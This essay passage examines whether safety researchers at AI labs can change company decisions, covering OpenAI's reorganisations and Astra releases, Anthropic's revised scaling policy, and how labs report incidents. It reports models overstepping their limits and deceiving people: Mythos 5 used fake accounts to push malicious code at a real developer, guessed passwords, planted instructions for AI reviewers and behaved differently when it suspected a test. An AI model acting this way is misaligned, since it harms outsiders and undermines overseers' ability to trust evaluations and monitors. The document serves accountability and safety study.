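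Staff also face informal limits on what they say in public. In an online discussion about whether lab researchers should take a public stance, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind described how he thought these limits worked. He said that large companies let staff speak to journalists or appear on podcasts if they trust them not to cause embarrassing headlines, and that communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. He thought someone who kept calling the race to superintelligence insane would probably lose permission to give interviews, but would risk being fired only if they ignored the ban. He said he tells the truth in interviews but avoids topics on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He was sad that some listeners might take what he says as his full opinion, and advised people to assume that anyone representing a large company is holding something back.

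He was arguing with a writer whose book calls for a global ban on building superintelligence. The writer saw a big difference between saying that AI is risky and saying "please shut everyone down including me". He argued that researchers who believe the second but say only the first give the impression that scientists have the danger under control. He thought that if even 12 respected people at one lab said the second, it could become easier for their colleagues, and eventually their leaders, to say it too.

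The DeepMind researcher doubted that more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, would agree to say such a thing. That is only a guess, but comparing it with the 1,300 who signed the July letter gives some idea of how much milder the letter was.

He also thought public statements could backfire. Executives dealing with bad press might come to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening to them about more important decisions. He preferred a frank memo circulated inside the company. The author replied that a lab that punishes staff for repeating what leading scientists already say is using its alignment researchers to look responsible. If researchers must stay quiet to keep their jobs, he would prefer them to resign and give that as the reason.

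Another participant, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, used to favour quiet influence but had changed his mind, partly because of his own behaviour. At OpenAI he felt a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, and for a time he feared being fired even though he hardly cared whether he stayed. This suggests that people can censor themselves well beyond what the company demands, and that a researcher who could easily find another job may still keep quiet.

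It is reasonable for an individual researcher to raise criticism privately, since a memo may well do more good than a viral post. But outsiders can't distinguish a researcher who argues fiercely in private from one who has stopped arguing, so defenders of safety teams can't cite private dissent as evidence of independence unless someone eventually reveals it.

The former OpenAI researcher suggested that people who want to speak out look for things to say that would make the company look plainly unjust if it fired them, so that even the punishment would help their cause. The October dismissals show how difficult this is. OpenAI said it had fired the three over their handling of information and had no objection to their opinions. Because it has not published the evidence, the public can't tell whether the punishment was unjust.

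## Can a committed safety team change what its company does?

Sincere staff can change a company's decision only if they have some authority over it or can persuade someone who does. A researcher may have feared AI for twenty years and still voice that fear in every meeting after a lab hires her, but the company can still release the model because nobody has to follow her recommendations.

Suppose a safety team spots the fault in nine out of ten dangerous models, and the company's leaders act on a third of its warnings. The leaders will stop three of the ten models. If the team never missed a fault, they would still stop only 3.3 on average. If they acted on two thirds of the original team's warnings, they would stop six. On these made-up numbers, a lab that already has good safety staff gains far more by listening to them than by hiring better ones.

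### Powers a company can withhold

Safety staff need at least five kinds of power, and a company can withhold each of them without changing anyone's beliefs:

- Computing power: managers can praise a project and turn down its requests for chips, which is what six people said happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team.
- A say over release: leaders can ask for a team's advice and keep the decision for themselves, or leave the team only a few days to test the model.
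- Reporting line: if the head of safety answers to the person who has to produce the next model, that person sets her priorities and may decide which of her warnings go any higher.
- Access to the board: directors can overrule executives only on problems they know about, and they hear about most problems from executives.
- Protection from dismissal: a company that can fire a researcher for how she handled information can remove her without objecting to anything she believes.

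OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the final decision on release and on how much remaining risk to accept. He also decides what resources the work gets.

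The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so a member who objects too often could lose her place at the end of the year without being dismissed. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can demand reports, but the researchers who run the tests may be several steps removed from both the board and the committee.

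Most companies reserve big decisions for the chief executive, and somebody has to weigh a tester's doubts against other considerations. The framework also lets ordinary employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and report violations. A researcher could therefore find out if the leaders had ignored the group's advice, although her confidentiality agreement might stop her from telling anyone outside the company.

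A written rule can also give people without a veto more influence. If a company has promised to hold back any model that crosses a threshold, a tester only has to show that the model crosses it, rather than persuade an executive that the danger justifies a delay. But how much the rule helps depends on its wording, and the company can rewrite it.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

After OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, it still had several groups working on the dangers of advanced AI. One of them, the Preparedness team, tested models for abilities that could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2024 the company moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave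 up the post in early 2025 to write code for a healthcare team. OpenAI said at the time that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that the Safety Advisory Group governed it.

The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when Miles Brundage resigned. The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months before OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026. OpenAI gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist, but he has since left the company. Also in February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness.

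Johannes Heidecke, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became its head of safety systems, left in a restructuring in July 2026. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's job, at first on an interim basis.

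The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, days after the company disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, which had repeated the report, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. On 18 August TNW added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) in a correction, and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. TNW added that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

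The two accounts mostly agree on who does what, but differ over whether three specialists who report to the head of safety still make up a team. The staff's influence depends more on whether someone sees all three areas and can take a combined objection to the company's leadership. According to OpenAI, Jain can. But Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, now works on the implications of self-improving AI, so the company no longer seems to have one person whose whole job is preparedness.

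OpenAI argues that integration gives safety staff more influence. Chen wrote that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". TNW adds that a central team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them.

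It is reasonable to argue that safety researchers have more influence when they work beside the developers. A reviewer who first sees a model when it is finished has to ask for a delay after the company has announced a date. Suppose a fault takes a week to fix while researchers are still planning the training, but two months once the model is ready. A manager who would refuse a two-month delay might agree to a week, and a safety researcher working beside the developers is more likely to notice the fault while the fix is still short.

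Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Both sides may be right, because integration can give safety staff more influence over hundreds of small choices but less over the final decision. It also surrounds them with colleagues who want the model finished, and newcomers' views tend to drift in that situation.

Even if each reorganisation made sense, so many in two years probably weakened the staff. Five months is not long for a leader to learn who makes the decisions and earn their trust. Staff can also hardly hold their company to promises they don't know about, and one former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

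Shared responsibility can also make failures harder to trace. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reports that Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, left in July 2026 and had no replacement. OpenAI said that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team". Bakalar had told a conference that no AI developer should rely on one person as its moral centre. She presumably meant that other people should help, but a company that spreads the work around can end up with nobody who has time for it.

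### What stopped the training in August?

OpenAI did slow work on one model that summer. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the company's highest category of cyberattack capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI said Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

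Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also stopped many other research jobs until it could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety and alignment work first.

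OpenAI attributed its decisions to the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, but it has not said who made them. The order of events suggests that the incident influenced the company more than persuasion by its safety staff did. Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations on its stronger models. The safety staff were presumably about as worried in June as they were in August, so their worry alone had not been enough to bring about the change. Some of them may have asked for wider monitoring without success, or they may have missed the gap too.

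Still, the incident seems to have given safety staff more power. Monitoring now takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers, which is a lot for a company short of chips. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They can therefore stop work while still uncertain, without having to prove to an executive that something is wrong. It would be useful to know how often they have done so, and whether anyone complained.

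The restraint on Astra itself was brief. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, and it was preparing stronger safeguards for release. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

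Four weeks may have been enough for a large and frightened company. But OpenAI wrote the standard, built the safeguards and judged whether they were adequate, so outsiders have little evidence either way. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. This suggests that the slowdown left a serious problem unsolved, though it doesn't show that the safeguards against hackers failed, because the finding concerns what the model does without being asked.

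Anthropic also restricted some of its work after incidents that summer. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites and that the company had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension probably made the tests less realistic, but it was a much smaller sacrifice than halting training would have been.

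### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain said this was because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported what it had done.

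OpenAI's cancellation of Astra 6.1 is the best public evidence that a lab's safety staff can stop a product. Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), and the head of safety systems announced the decision. The safety teams had begun reporting to a research executive two months earlier, which supports OpenAI's argument for integration. The decision also put business at risk. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it came a day before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

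Jackson expected people to call it a publicity stunt, but he noted that investors had been responding badly to talk of safety problems. A company that wanted to raise money and go public had better ways to attract attention than announcing that its newest model was deceptive.

However, other pressures pushed in the same direction as the staff. The UK institute published its findings about the previous Astra on the same day. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, published earlier that month, Siddiqui (2026) linked the company's new caution to resignations, former researchers' warnings and disclosures about escaped agents. He also reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A company with barely enough computing power for its existing customers gives up less by delaying a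 new model.

OpenAI's leaders were worried too. In early September the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jain may therefore have been making the case to people who already agreed, which would be weaker evidence of a safety team's power than prevailing over leaders who disagreed.

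Safety and commercial interests also partly coincide here. A company that uses an AI agent to work on its software doesn't want the agent to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have been a bad product as well as a dangerous one. A harder test would be a model that customers love but safety staff consider too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the first Astra, which was closer to that case.

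The safety staff probably supplied the evidence, and the company's recent embarrassments probably made its leaders more willing to act on it. Internal records could show how much each mattered. If Jain's team recommended against release before anyone had discussed the publicity, and the leaders had wanted to go ahead, her team deserves most of the credit. OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so the decision is closer to a postponement than a cancellation.

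On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI also proposed a change that could give safety staff more leverage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those nuclear and aviation companies make. The people who want to continue would have to show that the model is safe, whereas in an ordinary review a tester has to show that it is dangerous. Ambiguous evidence would therefore count against continuing. OpenAI is still working on the rules and treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

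In November OpenAI let METR and three other outside organisations begin assessing its work from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for resolving disputes, talking to employees and disclosing conflicts of interest. OpenAI's managers can't promote these assessors or cut their share awards, although the company could presumably end the arrangement. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had asked for outside auditors of this kind.

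### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Anthropic should be an easier place for safety staff to get their way. Samuel Marks says concern there tends to increase with seniority, so a worried researcher's boss is probably worried too. If a lack of sympathetic managers were the main obstacle, Anthropic would be the company most likely to accept a commercial loss for safety.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause training and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026, it published a third version without that commitment.

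Anthropic (2026) said the policy had pushed it to build better safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and that other labs had adopted similar policies, but it was also fairly frank about what had gone wrong. The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had done less than the company had hoped, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the strongest security measures alone.

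Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Competition was an important part of the reasoning. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued that if it paused and less careful companies did not, those companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

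Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund compared the versions for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they say the old promise to pause was never as firm as it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing toward catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Many people nevertheless thought the commitment was binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them.

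Anthropic had promised that, once a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level researchers, the company would make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new version also dropped that threshold and kept a later one, which a model reaches when it can compress two years of AI progress into one year. Anthropic no longer promises to make such a case at any capability level, although its risk reports may cover some of the same material.

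Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but became more positive. They think the reports are valuable, especially because the reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. They also accept Anthropic's point that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit when a model had crossed a threshold. But they think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also think the company could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying very capable models.

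Other critics were harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi wrote that the change abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous, and treated it as a question of trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that causing a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies, and that he had hoped they would become a minimum standard for regulation. A commenter on his post quoted an earlier description of these commitments, which said that companies would delay development if necessary. The commenter accepted that the description also mentioned escape clauses, but thought it would be odd if the promise had carried an unstated condition about what other companies did.

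Each version gave Anthropic more freedom to continue than the one before. This resembles the auditor who accepts a slightly worse practice every year, but a young company that had promised too much and learned from experience would likely do the same. The ambiguous biology tests were evidence that the old design worked badly, but weaker evidence for dropping the pause, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could also take that as a reason to wait.

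Nobody seems to have overruled the safety staff in this case. Karnofsky had spent years funding work on AI risk before he joined Anthropic, and he argued for the revision himself. So his earlier concern about AI risk didn't guarantee that he would defend the strictest rule.

### Understanding the risks and racing anyway

Jacob Coxon charged that people at Anthropic understand what is at stake but believe they have to get there first. He didn't say that executives ignore the safety teams. If he is right, giving safety staff more authority would make less difference than one might expect, because staff who agree with the company's strategy would rarely veto it.

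Sincere people can easily support a joint pause but oppose pausing alone. Suppose Anthropic's staff put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if every lab pauses, 15% if they all race, and 17% if Anthropic pauses alone and a more careless company takes the lead. They may be entirely honest in holding both views. But if they have overestimated how much safer their own lab is, and pausing alone would actually reduce the risk from 15% to 13%, then Anthropic should pause even if the others don't.

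The decision depends on a few percentage points that nobody can measure, and on how researchers compare their employer with its rivals. Staff at another lab could do the same calculation and conclude that their company must stay ahead. Governments can reason the same way. In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the country couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

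The argument from competition can be legitimate. OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Conditions like these give safety staff something to enforce. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report when a decision to proceed depends partly on how much risk the company adds to what already exists. Both can object at that point, but they may find the argument from competition as persuasive as the staff do.

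Even Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, so its safety staff may well win many arguments about particular tests and safeguards. They would have a harder time if they concluded that the company should not train its next model at all. Under the new policy, they could state in a risk report that the danger was unacceptably high, and Anthropic could publish the report and train the model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would alarm governments and the public as much as a pause would.

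## Does staff commitment show in the research that labs publish?

Even when a company is free to ignore a risk report, outsiders can still learn about the risks from it if they can believe it. Defenders of safety teams say outsiders can believe these reports because the people who write them feared AI before they were paid to study it.

### Where bias gets in

Suppose a safety researcher suspects that her company's chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. She needs records of real conversations to find out, but her manager would rather she tested the next model. Nobody writes the paper if she gives in, and if she does the study, she has to decide how to report it, including which users to count and whether to call a small effect modest or worrying. The company then decides whether and when she can publish it.

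Bias can enter through the choice of research question, the reporting of results or the decision to allow publication. A sincere researcher has the most control over the reporting, because she does the analysis and writes the draft. She has some control over the question, especially if she is senior, but she depends on the company for data and computing power. She has almost no control over whether the company allows her to publish.

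Even if researchers write every paper honestly, the published papers can mislead as a group. Suppose a lab's staff run 20 studies of a safeguard, and it works in 12 and fails in 8. The company lets them publish all 12 successes and half of the failures. Readers see 16 studies and find that the safeguard worked in 75% of them, when it worked in only 60% of all the studies run.

### Two accounts of one test

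The best check on reporting is an event that both insiders and outsiders describe. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could break into a simulated network, and had deliberately left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a project run by a real software developer who had no part in the test, and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. The developer never approved it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

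AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. In AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with a simulated internet. A model on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the developer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm anyone.

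After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model also gave bad reasons for treating the developer as fictional. For example, it often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the team found favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, so the team thinks the model was probably engaging in a form of "motivated reasoning".

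Anthropic's account is also unflattering to its model. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

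AISI's October report focuses on the worst run, while Anthropic also examined the other eight. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password in six of those runs, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code. Anthropic would have had little reason to go into these details if it wanted to play the incident down. However, AISI had already catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in August, 17 of them by Mythos 5, so some of what Anthropic described may not have been new.

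AISI also put eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated scenarios, to see whether the behaviour was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The figure was 8% or less for the other six, and zero for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. (Astra's result is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included statements that the results it was getting were fabricated.)

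Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models did much better, but they differ over why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI says it can't confidently credit training, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

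This matters a lot when deciding whether to trust the newer models. Suppose one of them attacks in 30% of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test 90% of the time, testers will see an attack rate of 3%, which looks like a huge improvement on 60%. The rate could be ten times higher in ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

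Anthropic's explanation is the one that suits its business, since it sells the newer models. But Anthropic may also be better placed to judge, because it knows how it trained them and AISI doesn't. The two explanations are compatible, so this looks more like a difference of emphasis than a distortion, though Anthropic's emphasis does favor the company, as a critic would predict.

One disagreement can't show whether a lab's reporting generally favors the lab. A reader could collect every case in which in-house and outside accounts of the same event differ, and count how often the in-house account is more favorable to the company. If there were no bias and each difference were equally likely to go either way, all ten out of ten in-house accounts would be more favorable about once in a thousand times. AISI reasoned similarly about Mythos 5, whose errors might have been innocent if they hadn't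 all gone in the same direction.

### How independent was the outsider?

AISI had its own reason to blame the model. It had chosen to connect the models to the internet and to run them without the safeguards that normally block hacking, and blaming the model would draw attention away from the test. Anthropic had a motive to draw attention to the test instead. In August it told the press that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate" AI agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

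AISI said that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and Anthropic's alignment team criticised the model's dishonesty. Each conceded the point it had most reason to avoid, which is good evidence that both reported honestly.

Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had worked entirely separately, but they shared and discussed their findings during the investigation. AISI ran its simulations on a version of Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic published, and used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the scenarios and classify what the models did. Opus 5 was also one of the models under test. If Opus 5 tends to overlook certain kinds of misconduct, AISI's results could miss them too. AISI has agreed to share the transcripts with METR, which will conduct its own review.

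The two reports are also weak evidence on whether Anthropic's staff were honest because of their convictions. AISI had made the incident public in August, and Anthropic knew that another organisation was analysing the same transcripts. An ordinary corporate team with no particular fear of AI might have been just as careful under those conditions.

### Failures a lab could have kept quiet

Failures that outsiders had not already reported are a better test of a lab's candour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access.

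Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which staff discovered in August while assembling transcripts for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The assessment has 22 authors, and some fit the defenders' description well, including Samuel Marks, who publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warnings that month, and Collin Burns, who had left OpenAI in 2024. The assessment also describes a weakness in one of Anthropic's own safeguards. Järviniemi and colleagues relay its finding that a monitoring system that reviews transcripts after the event would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack sound legitimate.

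Committed staff may well be the reason Anthropic looked so hard. But the company had told the victims, so the story could have come out anyway. OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in the same few months. If labs with quite different safety staff all did this, the background of Anthropic's researchers explains less of the disclosure. Sincerity also doesn't help researchers find failures, though it makes them willing to report them. Well-meaning staff had already searched and missed the fourth incident, which came to light because people were preparing material for an outside investigator.

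Some admissions concern mistakes that outsiders could hardly have discovered. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists several. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. It had also exposed models' written reasoning to "grading pressure", and a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that hides what it is doing. These admissions are probably the strongest evidence here that a lab's staff can get embarrassing facts published.

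The same staff's reassurances deserve less trust, because a captured team could easily have written them too. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", as quoted by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Anthropic argued in part that its assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model.

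The July test doesn't refute that, since it involved a different model. But the April conclusion depends on how well the company's assessment could find things nobody had thought of, and readers can learn very little about that from a researcher's long record of worrying about AI.

### What the labs choose to study

A lab can report its research honestly and still leave some questions unstudied. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and three colleagues tried to measure which questions researchers ask. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An AI model classified 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability. They credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

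They then searched all the titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. About 4% of the company papers covered any of these areas, compared with 6% of the university papers. Only six company papers dealt with how models influence people's behaviour, and none from either group covered addiction or users' relationships with chatbots.

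These figures are clearer evidence of neglect by both groups than of corporate bias. The gap between 4% and 6% is small, and it varies by topic. The universities published more than twice as many papers overall as the companies did. They published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies published 8, so the topic's share of university output was nearly three times as large. On accuracy, which includes made-up facts and coding errors, the universities published 28 papers and the companies 24, so the companies gave it about twice as large a share of their output.

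One would expect that pattern if commercial interest affected the choice of topic. Customers notice and complain when a model makes things up, so a company gains by fixing the problem. Misinformation mostly harms people who never paid for the product. However, the counts are small, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words.

The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% compared with 12% at the universities. Strauss's team left out system cards, the documents that labs release with new models, where a lab might discuss some of these harms. Their data also end before the incidents of 2026, which prompted several labs to publish on what their agents had done to real systems.

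Strauss's team blames the gaps partly on commercial incentives and partly on what it calls "x-risk" ideology, the belief that unlikely but catastrophic dangers from the model itself deserve the most attention. If that is right, hiring from the AI risk community won't correct a lab's choice of research questions and could narrow it. A researcher who fears uncontrollable AI and a manager who wants a more obedient model can easily agree on a project, and neither has much reason to bring up addiction.

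The researcher may still have chosen well. If she is right about the risk of extinction, alignment may matter more than all the neglected topics combined. But readers shouldn't treat a lab's published research as a fair sample of what could go wrong with its products, however much they trust the people who wrote it.

### Who decides what comes out

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI. Such an effect is hard for outsiders to detect, because a researcher who expects the company to refuse a paper may never write it, leaving no refusal to leak. Kokotajlo gave no count of blocked or abandoned papers.

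In December 2025 WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked outside the safety teams, had quit OpenAI after concluding that its economic research was drifting into advocacy. In a parting message, he told colleagues of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. WIRED's other sources said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses.

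OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work to help the public and policymakers understand AI's effects on the economy, including where disruption may arise. After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it was putting the technology into the world. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but it is also a reason for anyone who wants to know how many jobs AI will destroy to consult sources outside OpenAI.

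Neither complaint proves that OpenAI suppressed a particular finding. The company could answer them by publishing how many papers its staff submitted for review each year, how many it refused or delayed, and why. Without such figures, a fall in publications is hard to interpret. Strauss's team saw signs that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They mention that DeepMind may have held work back to protect its lead over competitors, but it was also shifting from research to a commercial product, Gemini, which would leave its staff less time to write papers.

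Labs have good reasons to withhold some research, such as instructions for getting round a safeguard, but they can still let outsiders see it in confidence. Anthropic's agreement with METR over its four incidents gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period in which the incidents occurred, and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic set the initial term at eight weeks, and both sides have to agree to any extension. While the agreement lasts, researchers can share awkward information with someone outside the company without first getting a paper approved.

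### What drug trials suggest

Medicine has much better data on how a sponsor's interests affect research. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues drew on 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who funded them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies would. The ratio for favourable findings on side effects was 1.37, but the data were too sparse to rule out no difference or a difference in the other direction.

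Lundh and colleagues found no difference between the company studies and other studies on most standard checks of method, and the company studies did better at keeping people from knowing who was getting which treatment. But the company studies' conclusions matched their own results less often than those of other studies did, which suggests some bias in interpretation as well.

A company can get favourable results even if all its researchers are honest. It can compare its drug with a weak rival, or with too low a dose of a good one. It can measure an outcome on which the drug is likely to do well, and leave disappointing trials unpublished. The doctors who run the trials can follow the plan and report exactly what they see, and most of them presumably care about their patients. The review didn't measure anyone's convictions, but these ratios would be surprising if caring about patients were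 enough to remove the effect of sponsorship.

AI companies could do the same. A lab might test a safeguard against clumsy attackers rather than skilled ones, or spend years comparing its new models with an unusually bad predecessor, such as Mythos 5.

The comparison has other weaknesses. A drug company nearly always wants to hear that its drug works, whereas an alarming result about a model can help a lab argue for regulation or make the model sound powerful. Safety researchers also build their reputations partly by finding failures, which conflicts with their employer's interest in reassuring results. Some of the effect in medicine may not be bias, since companies may fund trials of products that are more likely to succeed. For these reasons, the figure of 1.34 is not a reliable estimate for AI.

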